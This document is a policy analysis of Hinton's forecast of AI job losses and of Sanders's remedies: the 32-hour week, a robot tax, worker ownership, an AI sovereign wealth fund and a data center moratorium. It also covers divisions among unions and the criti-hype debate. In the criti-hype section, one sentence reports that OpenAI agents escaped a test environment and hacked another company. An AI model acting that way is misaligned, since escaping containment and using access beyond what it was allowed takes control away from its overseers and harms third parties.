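### Whether past data can count against a forecast about stronger models

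Hinton could reply that all these studies describe weaker models than people will soon be using. METR found that the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. The Danish results end when AI could handle only short tasks, and even the Stanford records stop in June 2026. The effect on jobs may also come suddenly. An employer still needs an accountant when software can do nine-tenths of her work, but might dismiss her once it can do all of it. Employment could then stay stable for years and fall rapidly without warning.

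This reply has some force, and it is the main reason the data can't settle the matter. In August 2026, Jackson and colleagues accepted that AI had not yet caused mass unemployment, but thought it naive to suppose it wouldn't have major effects on jobs.

METR's measure is weaker support for the reply than it appears, though. Its tasks are largely software projects, and the 27-hour figure comes from tasks with answers that a computer can check. A claims adjuster's work can rarely be checked that way. An employer might also save little by using a model that fails half the time, because someone would have to find and repair the failures. Between July 2025 and June 2026, the time horizon probably grew about eightfold at METR's rate, while the Stanford gap went from 15% to 19%. Either employment responds to AI with a long delay, or most people keep their jobs for reasons other than their ability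 to do longer tasks.

Companies that adopt AI early could help to decide between these explanations. Suppose that by the end of 2028 a large group of insurers, banks and software firms has used strong AI agents throughout its work for two years. If these firms still employ about as many claims staff and programmers as similar firms without agents, and still hire beginners, a delay in adoption can't be the explanation. The same would be true if they had cut staff but those workers had found comparable jobs about as fast as anyone else. A large rise in national productivity with unemployment still near 4% would be stronger evidence against Hinton's forecast, because it would mean that AI was doing a great deal of work and people had found other work.

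Three developments would also support Hinton's forecast, even before any mass unemployment. The gap would spread from people in their early twenties to people in their thirties and forties. Companies would start dismissing experienced staff in exposed occupations instead of just leaving vacancies open. The share of the unemployed who had been looking for work for more than six months would rise without a recession to explain it. By mid-2026 the Stanford researchers had found no comparable gap among experienced workers and no increase in young workers leaving exposed jobs. The slower job finding Kaymak reported is the closest thing so far to the trap Hinton described.

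## Sanders's proposals for sharing the gains from AI

Sanders began proposing remedies well before anyone could tell from the job data whether Hinton was right. In October 2025, the Senate HELP Committee staff listed nine, including a shorter workweek, a robot tax and more worker ownership. Some, such as paid family leave and a ban on companies buying back their own shares, have little to do with AI, and Sanders had supported most of the nine for years. Representative Mark Takano, a California Democrat, first introduced the bill for a 32-hour week in 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out. Sanders was mostly using AI as a new argument for a program he already had. The main addition is public ownership of AI companies, which he proposed in June 2026.

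| Proposal | Who pays | Who receives | What triggers it | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-hour week | Employers, through higher hourly pay | Workers with a right to overtime | Work beyond 32 hours a week | Congress sets the limit; employers choose between overtime and hiring |
| Robot tax | Large companies that replace workers | Workers harmed by AI | Replacing a worker with a machine (no definition yet) | Congress |
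| Worker ownership | Existing shareholders | Current employees | Company size (no threshold yet) | Company boards, with workers electing at least 45% of the members |
| Public ownership | Existing shareholders of AI companies | The public, through a fund | More than $200 million a year in AI revenue | Seven commissioners; Congress controls the spending |

### A 32-hour week without loss of pay

Sanders and Rep. Mark Takano reintroduced their 32-hour workweek bill on 8 September 2026. Employers now owe overtime pay to "nonexempt" employees, who are mostly hourly workers, after 40 hours a week. The bill would lower that limit to 32 hours, according to Takano's office in *Rep. Takano, Sen. Sanders Reintroduce 32 Hour Workweek Act* (2026). The 2024 version, the *Thirty-Two Hour Workweek Act*, would have lowered the limit in steps to 38, 36, 34 and finally 32 hours. Under an earlier version, employers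 couldn't cut weekly pay or benefits to match the shorter hours, according to a fact sheet from Sanders's office, also titled *Thirty-Two Hour Workweek Act*.

Suppose a call center has ten agents who each work 40 hours a week at $25 an hour, earning $1,000. Cutting the week to 32 hours removes 20% of the working time, but output per hour has to rise by 25% to keep total output the same, because 32 × 1.25 = 40. Hourly pay also has to rise by 25%, to $31.25, to keep weekly pay at $1,000.

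If AI lets each agent handle 25% more calls an hour, the same calls take 320 hours of work a week instead of 400. The owner can lay off two agents, keep the other eight at 40 hours each, and save $2,000 a week. Or the owner can keep all ten at the same weekly pay for 32 hours each, which gives everyone an extra day off but saves nothing.

If output per hour doesn't rise, someone has to work the eight hours cut from the week. Forty hours of work then cost $1,250 if the owner hires more people at $31.25 an hour, or $1,375 if the same agent stays on at time and a half, so the owner has a reason to hire. But both figures are well above the previous $1,000, and replacing an hour of work with software saves the owner at least a quarter more than before. Sanders wants a shorter week to soften the effects of automation, but it could therefore speed automation up.

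Output per hour would also have to rise quickly. It would need to grow by 25% to make up for the shorter week, and under the 2024 schedule the 32-hour limit could take effect three and a half years after the bill became law. That would require growth of about 6.6% a year. American productivity usually grows by around 2% a year, a rate at which a 25% increase would take more than 11 years, and economists have found little sign so far that AI has sped up this growth.

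Sanders argues that workers earned a shorter week long ago. In *Sanders, Takano Reintroduce Bill to Move Toward 32-Hour Workweek*, his office says that American workers are more than 400% more productive than in the 1940s. It also cites an American Psychological Association figure that about 80% of workers would be happier and just as productive in a four-day week. To produce as much in 32 hours as in 40, a worker has to do 25% more per hour. Some office workers could probably manage that by skipping meetings, but a nurse can't look after a patient faster. A hospital post staffed around the clock takes 168 hours a week, so it needs 4.2 nurses working 40 hours each or 5.25 working 32. The shorter week would be good for nurses, whose largest union has endorsed the bill, but the extra staff would be expensive for whoever pays the hospital.

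The two sponsors also published different accounts of wages on the same day. Sanders's office wrote that wages are lower than they were 53 years ago, while Takano's wrote that they have risen by 33.7% since 1979. The 2025 staff report used weekly earnings, and Sanders's office is probably doing the same. Weekly earnings fall when people work fewer hours, so they are an awkward measure to use in a campaign for a shorter week.

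Schor also argued for the 32-hour week in her Senate testimony. But lowering the overtime limit to 32 hours wouldn't shorten the week for most programmers and accountants, who are exempt from overtime rules. It would cover call-center agents but leave out many of the young office workers for whom the evidence of an AI effect is strongest.

### What a robot tax would tax

The staff proposed a robot tax on large corporations, with the revenue going to workers harmed by AI. According to Particle News, Sanders later told the *Washington Examiner* that he would introduce a bill, with details to come. No bill text seems to have followed, so the tax rate, the definition of a robot and the method for counting replaced workers remain unsettled.

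The economic case for such a tax is fairly good if the model by Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas is right. In the seven-company example, an annual tax of $15,000 per replaced job would make each employer pay for the sales its competitors lose, and automation would stop at 35% of jobs instead of 65%. The government could pass the money on to the displaced workers. A tax of $32,500 would stop the replacement altogether and so raise nothing. Congress would have to balance preventing displacement against raising money to compensate for it.

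The usual objection to a robot tax is that robots are hard to define. In his June 2026 bill on public ownership, Sanders defined advanced robotics as mechanical systems that use AI to do tasks with some independence from direct human control. A robot tax using this definition would clearly cover a self-driving truck, but it would not cover Hinton's example of displacement, a chatbot that answers a bank's phones, because a chatbot isn't mechanical.

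Counting the replaced workers may be harder still. A tax on layoffs would miss the jobs that companies never fill. It would also favor new companies. An old insurer that replaced 500 claims staff with software would owe the tax, while a new competitor that started with software and 20 people would owe nothing.

Congress could avoid these problems by cutting subsidies for machines. The staff report criticizes the 2025 tax law for expanding write-offs for new equipment by $360 billion over ten years, and Congress could reverse that expansion without defining a robot. But the write-offs also cover tractors and hospital scanners, so reversing the expansion would slow investment both in machines that replace workers and in machines that help them. Any broad tax on automation has this drawback, and its supporters have to argue that the displacement it prevents is worth the lost productivity.

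### Shares and board seats for workers

The staff's proposal would require large corporations to give workers at least 20% of their stock. A company with 100 shares could do this by issuing 25 new ones to its workers, who would then own 25 of 125 shares. The existing shareholders would bear the cost because their stake would fall to 80%, and the company would spend no cash.

How much each worker gains from profit sharing depends on how many people share the profit. Walmart made $19.4 billion in 2024 and has about 2.1 million employees worldwide, so a fifth of its profit comes to roughly $1,850 each, if the company paid all of it out. Workers at a highly profitable AI company with a few thousand employees would get far more. A call-center agent who lost her job to that company's software would get nothing from it, and nothing from her old employer unless the law let her keep shares there.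 Profit sharing spreads gains among people who still have jobs, which is a reasonable aim but doesn't help much with mass unemployment.

Board seats might do more, because a board can decide how a company uses AI. The staff want workers to elect at least 45% of directors at large corporations, and compare this with Germany, where employees of big companies elect up to half of the supervisory board. On a board of eleven, five worker directors could see automation plans early and argue for retraining, but the other six could outvote them.

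The staff also propose an Employee Ownership Bank, which would provide more than $10 billion in loans, guarantees and other help to workers who want to buy the businesses they work for. This part is voluntary, and it would suit a machine shop whose owner is retiring much better than a data center.

The best evidence in the report that workers can influence automation comes from union contracts. Dockworkers on both coasts have negotiated protections against replacement by machines, and testers at the Microsoft-owned games company ZeniMax have an agreement that commits the company to using AI in ways that support their work. These workers won their agreements through unions, without a new tax or federal commission, but most American workers don't have a union.

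### The American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act

Sanders introduced his plan for public ownership on 18 June 2026 as S. 4825, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026). He described it as a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the largest AI companies. A company would pay by issuing new shares to the Treasury until the public owned half of it, so a company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million. The government would pay nothing for them, and the existing owners' stake would fall by half. If the company later issued more shares, including to its own staff, it would owe the Treasury an equal number.

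The tax would apply to any company with more than $200 million a year in revenue from AI data centers, AI chips and computers, advanced robotics or large AI models. A model would count as large if its training took at least 10^25 operations, a threshold the Treasury would adjust each year. Companies that also do other business, such as Google and Amazon, would have 90 days to split off the AI part. By comparison, the telephone company AT&T took about two years to break itself up after agreeing to do so in 1982.

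Under Sanders's bill, a company that handed over too few shares would face a public stake of 60% instead of 50%. This is much harsher than the bill's $1 million penalty for not filing a tax return, which would be small for a company worth hundreds of billions. Leddy, in *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity*, incorrectly reports the $1 million as the penalty for failing to hand over the shares.

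An Independent Commission for Democratic AI would manage the shares. Its seven members would include one representative of labor and others with experience in AI, privacy, public safety and managing large funds. The president would nominate them and the Senate would confirm them for five-year terms, with no more than four from one party. Members couldn't own shares in AI companies or work for one within five years of leaving the commission.

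Sanders's office described the candidates as coming from "a list of bipartisan names provided by Congress". Under the bill, the Senate majority leader would write the lists for four seats and the Speaker of the House would write the lists for the other three. They would only have to consult the minority, and only on five of the seats. When Sanders introduced the bill, both leaders and the president were Republicans, so people who opposed nearly everything else he wanted from AI policy would have chosen the commission.

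The commission would cast all the votes attached to the public's shares and put its own representatives on company boards. These representatives could favor worker welfare, public safety or the environment over profit, and shareholders couldn't sue them for it. The Treasury would receive half of every class of share, including any special shares that give founders extra votes, so a founder with 60% of the votes would be left with 30%. With half the votes, the commission could block any proposal that needed a majority, but it would need other shareholders' support to pass its own.

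The Washington Examiner's *Sanders AI plan would create seven-member commission with vast influence over economy* describes these powers as "vast influence". That seems fair for AI companies, but the commission would have no votes at the insurers and banks that buy AI and decide whom to dismiss. Sanders told reporters that its members could work to stop decisions that might lead to widespread job loss, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). They could perhaps stop OpenAI from selling a product, but a bank could still use a competitor's.

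Another clause forbids the commission from voting in ways that coordinate the behavior of competing companies. This sensibly guards against a government cartel, but it also makes it hard to see how the commission could slow down all the leading companies at once, which Sanders says the public must be able to do. If it slowed only one, that company's customers could switch to a competitor.

### Whether the fund could pay $1,000 a year

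*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, estimates that the fund would have been worth about $7 trillion at June 2026 prices. The bill would let Congress spend 5% of the fund's average value each year on direct payments, health care, education and housing. At $7 trillion, that would be $350 billion a year, or a little over $1,000 for each person in the country if all of it went to direct payments.

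The bill doesn't allow these payments to force a sale of the shares. Sanders told reporters that the money would come from dividends, and acknowledged that many AI companies don't make a profit yet. Even for profitable companies, 5% is a lot. To give the public $350 billion in dividends, the companies would have to pay the same amount to their private shareholders, for a total of $700 billion, which is more than all the companies in the S&P 500 paid in dividends in 2024.

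The $7 trillion is probably also too high, because investors would pay less for shares in a company whose directors could put other goals ahead of profit. Sanders's office says that the companies, not the federal government, would bear the losses if the companies lose value. The government would have paid nothing for its shares, but if the shares lost half their value, the yearly payment would fall to about $500. Alaska's oil fund, which Sanders cites as a precedent, paid each resident $3,284 in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025.

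The Senate referred the bill to its Finance Committee on the day Sanders introduced it. BillTrack50's page *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) lists no later action and only one sponsor. The bill seems to have had no hearing or vote by December 2026. It will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so Sanders would have to introduce it again.

### The meeting with Sam Altman

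Altman asked to see Sanders in the first week of June 2026, just after the senator had announced his plan, and they talked in Sanders's office for nearly an hour. The meeting was private, and the public accounts of it come from people familiar with the conversation and from Sanders's spokesperson, both quoted in *Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman's private one-hour meeting* (Cappelletti and Kim, 2026).

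Altman told Sanders that he too wanted the public to own part of the AI companies and offered to work with him on the general idea, but said he couldn't support a 50% stake. OpenAI had already proposed a "public wealth fund" that would give every citizen a share in the growth from AI. Sanders wanted half so that the public would have decision-making power. He also objected to the industry's spending on elections. His spokesperson said that Altman hadn't committed to any of this. Altman called the conversation "great" and said they "obviously don't agree on everything".

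Sanders and Altman's disagreement about the percentage was about control. By Sanders's figures, a 10% stake would pay each American about $200 a year, but it would leave the companies' present owners with 90% of the votes. Altman could accept a smaller stake as a cost of doing business, and perhaps as a way to make the public less hostile. Two weeks later, Sanders told Roll Call and other reporters that the money isn't enough because the public also needs "the ability to stand up and say no".

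President Trump's position was closer to Altman's. He spoke that week of a partnership in which the public would benefit from AI's success, and his administration had already taken a 10% stake in the chipmaker Intel. Sanders, Trump and Altman all supported the idea of public shares in AI companies, but only Sanders wanted the shares to carry a veto.

### Objections to public ownership

Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that a government can't regulate AI companies neutrally if it owns part of them. Leddy quotes him as saying that the government already buys from them, taxes them and investigates them. In *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, Kimball (2026) adds that the government would have reasons to make sure these companies never fail.

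Sanders anticipated part of this problem. His bill bans using the fund to rescue an AI company, and the commission would be separate from the agencies that enforce the law. Supporters could also point out that the government already takes 21% of corporate profits in tax and still regulates corporations. But few voters notice how much tax a company pays, and they would notice a smaller check. If a new safety rule cut the value of AI companies by a tenth, each American would receive about $100 less a year. Congress could also rescue a failing company with money from outside the fund, and might feel more pressure to do so if every household had a stake.

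DeHaven also rejects the comparison with Norway and Alaska, whose funds came from natural resources that their governments already owned or controlled. Sanders replies that AI is a public resource too, because companies trained it on books, songs, journalism and conversations that other people produced. This is a good argument for payment, though perhaps writers and musicians should be paid before the Treasury. It also doesn't apply to companies that make chips or cooling equipment for data centers, which didn't build their businesses on other people's creative work but could still owe half their stock under the bill. Courts would probably have to decide whether the stock transfer is a tax or a seizure of property that requires compensation.

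Other critics expect companies to move abroad, according to Beecher Local's *Sanders bill would give U.S. stake in AI companies* (2026). The bill would still treat many companies that moved as American, for instance if their managers and a quarter of their staff stayed in the United States. In theory, this should prevent most relocations, but it would not stop founders from starting new companies in London or Singapore.

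Investors in new companies would also face the tax, because it applies whenever a company's AI revenue passes $200 million. An investor who expected a startup to be worth $10 billion would have to plan on the public owning half of it. Some startups would never raise the money to begin. Sanders may not mind this much, since he wants AI to slow down and has separately proposed a data center moratorium. But slower growth would also make the fund worth less, so the fund can't easily both restrain AI companies and benefit from their rapid growth.

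### Which remedies Hinton supports

Hinton has clearly backed one economic remedy in public, a universal basic income, which is a fixed payment to everyone whether or not they work. In May 2024 he told the BBC that people in Downing Street, the British prime minister's office, had consulted him and that he had "advised them that universal basic income was a good idea". The BBC's *We'll need universal basic income* reports that he was worried about AI taking "lots of mundane jobs" and expected the new wealth to go to the rich instead of to the people who lost their jobs.

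Hinton sounded less satisfied with basic income by September 2025, when he dismissed Altman's version of it in the interview that Fortune summarized. But he doesn't seem to have withdrawn the advice he gave earlier in Britain, and his objection about dignity is compatible with it. A basic income can keep people fed without replacing what they got from being useful at work, and Hinton may well think it necessary but not enough.

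Hinton does not endorse the 32-hour week, a robot tax, worker-elected boards or the wealth fund in any of his reported remarks. He appeared with Sanders at Georgetown seven months before Sanders introduced the fund bill, so the appearance isn't evidence that he supports it. His advice on basic income commits him to some redistribution, but a government could pay for that with an ordinary income tax, without changing who owns OpenAI.

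Some of Sanders's remedies would also work better than others if Hinton's forecast came true. A shorter week shares out the work that employers still need people to do, and worker ownership rewards those who still have jobs. If AI could do nearly every job better and more cheaply, as Hinton fears, there would be little work left to share and few employees to own anything. A robot tax and a public fund could still pay people, but a $7 trillion fund would be far too small to replace their wages. At 5% a year it would pay out $350 billion, while replacing $60,000 a year for each of the 97 million jobs in the staff's estimate would cost $5.8 trillion a year. Sanders's office expects the fund to grow with the companies, and it might grow enormously if AI replaced that many workers, but it would have to reach about $116 trillion to cover those wages at the same payout rate.

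Sanders shares Hinton's concern about dignity. In his February Senate speech, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he said work gives people meaning and connects them to each other, and asked what happens when millions lose that. Neither a yearly check nor Altman's basic income addresses that loss. The shorter week comes closest, because all ten call-center agents keep their jobs and colleagues as long as the company needs 320 hours of human work a week.

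## The data center moratorium and the dispute among unions and the left

Sanders also wants to stop AI companies from building data centers, where they train and run their models, until Congress passes protections for workers and the public. He and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, announced the moratorium bill on 25 March 2026, almost three months before his bill on public ownership. Voters dislike data centers, so the moratorium is probably his most popular idea about AI, but many of the union members he wants to protect build data centers for a living.

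### What the bill would stop

The U.S. Senate bill covers any site that companies use to develop or run AI models at scale. It also covers sites that can draw more than 20 megawatts if they supply at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack or cool their hardware with liquid. The bill would bar anyone from building or upgrading these sites, even where work has already begun. Data centers already operating could keep running.

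The halt would end only if Congress passed one or more laws expressly lifting it. These laws would have to require the federal government to review and approve AI products before their release, prevent job displacement and share the companies' wealth with the public. Future data centers couldn't raise consumers' electricity bills, harm the environment or receive government subsidies, and nearby communities could reject them. These facilities would also have to create union jobs with prevailing wages, registered apprenticeships and project labor agreements, which set pay and conditions for everyone working on a construction project.

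Under the labor provisions, electricians and others who build data centers would get union contracts and apprenticeship programs, but claims adjusters and others who may lose work to AI would get only unspecified "policies" to prevent displacement. No law could guarantee that AI displaces nobody, so in practice Congress would have to decide when it had done enough.

The Senate sent the bill to the Commerce Committee on the day of the announcement, and its records show no later action. Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version on 24 June with nine Democratic cosponsors, whom her office lists in *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). Like the public ownership bill, both versions will lapse when the current Congress ends.

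### Whether a halt would give workers bargaining power

The moratorium would give AI companies that want to build data centers a reason to help write worker protections into law, because blocking those protections would also keep the companies from building. Currently, a company that dislikes a proposed protection only has to keep Congress from passing it. In *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), Sanders's office describes the purpose more modestly, as slowing AI down "to give democracy a chance to catch up".

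Congress would hold the bargaining power, though, and if it had enough votes to halt construction, it could probably pass the protections directly. The halt might still be easier to pass, because people with no opinion on profit sharing may feel strongly about a data center near their home. But a later Congress could repeal the halt with a one-sentence bill, without passing any protections.

Existing data centers are a bigger problem, because employers could keep replacing workers with AI that runs in them. A shortage of computing power would raise the price of AI and save some jobs, but perhaps not many. In the earlier example of seven companies, AI does a $50,000 job for $15,000, so its price could triple and the first replacements would still save money. Companies that already own many data centers might even profit from the shortage. They would have less reason to bargain than OpenAI,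 which has promised investors and suppliers an enormous amount of new capacity.

Efficiency gains would also leave workers without much protection during a moratorium, though the halt would still put pressure on companies. Suppose a company has ten data centers and plans to add five a year, while better software lets the same chips do 50% more work each year. After three years of building, it would have 25 centers doing the work of 84 of the original ones. Under a moratorium, it would still have ten, doing the work of 34. The company would lose 60% of its planned capacity, which is a strong reason to make a deal, but workers would still face more than three times as much AI as before.

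Newer chips could add still more capacity to the same buildings. The bill doesn't define "upgrading", but its definition of a data center includes server racks, so replacing their contents would probably count as upgrading.

Companies could also try to build abroad, so the bill would ban exports of chips and computers for AI data centers to countries without comparable laws. Probably no country has such laws, so the ban would apply to Canada and Japan as well as China from the first day. That would make it much harder for companies that depend on American hardware to build abroad. But factories in Taiwan make most of the advanced chips that American companies design, so the ban's effect would depend heavily on how the Commerce Department treated chips that never enter the United States. Chinese chipmakers could still sell to anyone who wanted to build a data center.

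### The objection about China

Senator Mark Warner, who has forecast 25% unemployment among recent graduates, objects that a moratorium would help China get ahead in AI. He represents Virginia, which has more data centers than any other state. John Fetterman, a Democratic senator from Pennsylvania, has attacked the bill for similar reasons.

Fox News reported that Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez heard the same objection at their March press conference. Sanders replied that "in a sane world" American leaders would sit down with China's and agree on how to avoid a technology that could destroy humanity. Ocasio-Cortez, without addressing China, said that development could continue once companies supplied their own energy and stopped relying on the public to pay for their infrastructure.

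An agreement would be better than a race, but the bill would begin the American halt immediately, whatever China did. Its findings quote Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as favoring a slowdown or pause if others joined in. The export ban would make it harder for Chinese companies to catch up, but they have their own chips and have become good at getting more out of weaker ones.

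The objection is serious as a point about national power, but it has less to do with jobs, since a call-center agent can lose her job to an American model as easily as to a Chinese one.

### Unions that build data centers and unions that fear AI

The table shows where seven labor organizations stood on a halt by the end of August 2026.

| Organization | Members | Position |
|---|---|---|
| International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers (IBEW) | About 900,000 electrical workers | Opposes a halt |
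| North America's Building Trades Unions (NABTU) | More than 3 million construction workers | Promotes data centers, with labor standards |
| AFL-CIO | Nearly 15 million workers in 65 unions | Wants "responsible" growth with union labor |
| American Federation of Teachers | Nearly 2 million, mostly educators | Doesn't support a halt |
| AFSCME | State and local government workers | Affiliates should consider supporting state and local halts |
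| Association of Flight Attendants | Cabin crew | Wants a slowdown but hasn't endorsed the bill |
| National Nurses United | Registered nurses | Has endorsed the bill |

A halt would hurt construction workers first. Without data centers, private nonresidential construction spending in June 2026 would have been nearly 8% lower than a year earlier, according to *Why Isn’t American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026). Data center spending reached a record $6.5 billion in July. Electricians live on unemployment benefits between projects, so even a short halt could cost an electrician a year's pay. In May the IBEW asked its members to lobby Congress against bans. The union warned in a memo, quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Labor Unions Divided Over Data Center Construction, AI Use* (2026), that bans "would eliminate critical opportunities for union workers".

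The building trades have also formed alliances with AI companies. At its conference in April, NABTU (2026) announced a project labor agreement for OpenAI's Stargate site in Michigan and a training partnership with Microsoft. In September the IBEW and four other unions joined OpenAI, the investment firm Blackstone and others in the American Infrastructure Alliance. Nichols (2026), in *AI giants, unions join forces for data center fight*, reports that the alliance plans campaigns in seven states to agree on standards with officials and prevent moratoriums.

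These unions do want rules. In January NABTU supported a Senate bill by Chris Van Hollen that would set labor standards for data center construction. But they use their influence against anything that might slow the work. Katie Muth, a Pennsylvania state senator quoted by Fortune (2026), struggled to win fellow Democrats' support for her bill to regulate data centers because unions backed a weaker one.

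Stephen Lerner, who organized janitors in the 1980s and 90s, thinks the building trades are making a mistake even by their own standards. In Portside's *It’s Time for Labor To Join the Fight Against Data Centers and Tech Oligarchy* (2026), he recalls that building Washington's Metro in the 1970s and 80s kept union members busy while other construction work in the area went to nonunion firms. About 80% of American construction workers belonged to unions at the end of World War II, and 11% do now. Lerner expects data centers to bring the same short boom and long decline. The history is a good warning, but an electrician would have to give up wages now to avoid a decline that may come later.

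The building trades could also use their leverage to help other workers. In Jacobin's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement* (2026), Ginny Hogan argues that public hostility to AI puts construction unions in a good position to demand job protection and profit sharing from AI companies. This would give workers bargaining power without an act of Congress. The unions could ask for a lot because OpenAI needs both their skills and their support at council meetings. So far, their agreements seem to cover mainly work and training for their own members.

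Unions whose members face automation don't agree with each other either. National Nurses United has endorsed the bill, but its co-president Jamie Brown has mostly complained that hospitals use AI to justify unsafe staffing, override nurses' judgment and monitor them. Tyler Turner, who leads a union of office workers, the group most exposed to AI, has called on labor to unite against data center construction. Bomey (2026) reports in *Why unions are split over AI as data centers take off* that the Teamsters want a human "safety operator" in every robotaxi and self-driving truck. That requirement would protect truck drivers much more directly than a halt to data center construction.

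The position of the teachers' union is harder to explain by its members' interests. Its president, Randi Weingarten, stood beside Sanders when he called for the moratorium, but later said the union was asking for safeguards and deferring to the AFL-CIO. The union also has a training partnership with Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic.

The AFL-CIO, the federation to which most of these unions belong, settled on a compromise in June. In *We Want Good Jobs Today and Tomorrow* (2026), its delegates demanded bargaining over AI at work, a stronger safety net and a share of the economic gains for workers. They also demanded that union members build and operate data centers, and that the owners pay their fair share of energy and water costs. The resolution doesn't call for a moratorium. Chrissy Lynch, who leads the federation in Massachusetts, and other leaders at the convention made clear they don't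 support one, according to Axios' *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections* (2026).

Many of these demands are also among Sanders's conditions for lifting the moratorium. The federation disagrees with him mainly about timing, since it wants construction to continue while unions fight for the rules. That keeps its members employed but gives up the pressure a halt would put on companies. Sara Nelson, who leads the flight attendants, said the resolution didn't go far enough.

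### Public opinion and the midterm elections

About seven in ten Americans oppose having an AI data center built in their area, according to a Gallup poll that Mills Rodrigo cites. Some of them may be happy for it to be built elsewhere, so they don't necessarily want a national halt. In a poll by the American Infrastructure Alliance, 67% of people in Ohio viewed data centers unfavorably and 18% favorably. Nichols reports that these numbers flipped when the question included promises of low electricity costs, jobs and tax revenue. The alliance had an incentive to test attractive promises, and people may not believe them outside a poll. But the result suggests that many opponents care more about their bills than about who owns AI.

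AFSCME's 2026 resolution *Data Centers* lists water use, electricity costs, lost tax revenue, pollution and noise as reasons to consider local moratoriums, but it doesn't mention jobs lost to AI.

States have moved faster than Congress. Thibault (2026) reports in *New York contractors decry state’s data center moratorium, the nation’s first* that New York became the first state to impose a moratorium in July, when Governor Kathy Hochul stopped new permits until the state had rules for the largest data centers. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, who was once enthusiastic about data centers, halted approvals in August. Companies can satisfy demands about power and water without helping displaced workers, so such halts could end without giving Sanders what he wants.

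In November Democrats won the midterm elections, and several local measures against data centers succeeded. Lerner argued in Portside that the revolt against data centers played a key role in the Democratic victory. He has a reason to emphasize the revolt because he wants unions to join it, and voters had many other complaints.

The results make a hearing for the bill more likely, since the majority party in each chamber chooses the committee chairs, but they do little to improve its chances of becoming law. Only ten House Democrats, including Ocasio-Cortez, put their names to it, and some Democratic senators, such as Warner and Fetterman, would vote against it. The building trades would also campaign against it. President Trump could veto it until January 2029, and Congress is very unlikely to reach the two-thirds majorities needed to override him.

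### Criti-hype and Hinton's warnings

The left also disagrees about whether Sanders should be repeating warnings like Hinton's. In 2021 the technology scholar Lee Vinsel coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that repeats a company's inflated claims about its technology and so helps to advertise it. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna have made this charge against people who warn that AI could destroy humanity. They regard language models as programs that string likely words together without understanding them. When Sanders hosted a panel on AI's existential threat, they criticized it in their podcast episode *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole* (2026).

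In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), the British socialist writer Richard Seymour explains why such warnings might be good for business. A technology that could end the human race sounds important enough to deserve a huge share of society's money. He observes that executives have kept issuing the warning and writes, "It hasn't hurt business." He thinks the warnings also distract people from damage AI is already doing. Branko Marcetic adds in Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026) that exaggerating AI's abilities encourages armies and hospitals to use it before it is ready, and makes people more likely to trust its mistakes.

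The best argument the critics offer a labor movement comes from Scherer, who describes companies using the threat of replacement to make workers accept lower pay and harder work. A call-center manager could tell agents that software will soon do their jobs, then offer them a smaller raise. If the agents have heard a Nobel laureate say there will be no other jobs to go to, they may take it, even if the software doesn't work yet. A forecast of mass unemployment can therefore cost workers money before anyone loses a job, whether or not the forecast is true.

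But workers who dismiss a real threat will also bargain badly. The dockworkers won protections against automation because they took the threat seriously years before machines could do most of their work. Scherer thinks a crash in AI investment, not automation, is the true risk to jobs. If so, the moratorium is dangerous, because suddenly halting construction could set off the crash.

Leigh Phillips answered the critics from the left that September in a *Jacobin* article, *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (Phillips, 2026). He accepted that earlier fashions such as the metaverse give people good reason to be suspicious, but pointed out that the story of the boy who cried wolf doesn't show that there are no wolves. A warning can help sell a product and still be true, so people have to look at the evidence. He cited OpenAI agents that escaped from a test environment and hacked another company,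 and warnings from people with no AI to sell, such as the governor of the Bank of England. He also quoted Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic and insisted that his colleagues' fear of extinction was "not a marketing stunt".

Phillips is right that a speaker's motives don't settle whether a claim is true. The critics' view of AI as elaborate autocomplete has also become hard to defend, now that models can complete software tasks that take a skilled person more than a day. Coxon's sincerity is weaker evidence, because a sincere warning may attract investors just as well as a cynical one. Phillips's evidence is about hacking and bank security, and an AI that can break into a company's computers won't necessarily put its accountants out of work. He therefore defends Hinton's fear of losing control of AI better than he defends the forecast of mass unemployment.

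Hinton is useful to Sanders here because the charge of advertising doesn't fit him well. He left Google in 2023 and has no AI product to promote. The moratorium bill's findings begin with the warnings or plans of ten people, and Hinton is the only one who isn't a chief executive, the head of an AI lab or a billionaire.

The bill quotes Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20% chance that AI will wipe out humanity and mentions his support for a ban on superintelligence, but it doesn't cite him on jobs. Its job forecasts come from people like Mustafa Suleyman, who predicted that AI would fully automate most white-collar work within 12 to 18 months. Suleyman runs the AI division at Microsoft, which sells the software that would do this. As in his op-ed and his CNN interview, Sanders cites Hinton, his most independent source, only on the danger that critics consider a distraction. Quoting what Hinton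 told him about jobs at Georgetown would have better answered the charge of criti-hype.

Other supporters of the moratorium put less weight on extinction. Where Sanders's office wrote that the bill would protect "the future of humanity" from harmful AI products, Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's office wrote "long-term economic and social stability", although she also spoke of "existential harm". The AFL-CIO delegates sounded closer to Bender and Hanna than to Hinton, dismissing "false, utopian visions" of AI and calling the technology "often fundamentally flawed". Their demands for limits on surveillance and a say in how employers use the technology would make sense even if AI never became smarter than people.

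## The pause letter, the superintelligence ban bill and the September 2026 Senate briefing

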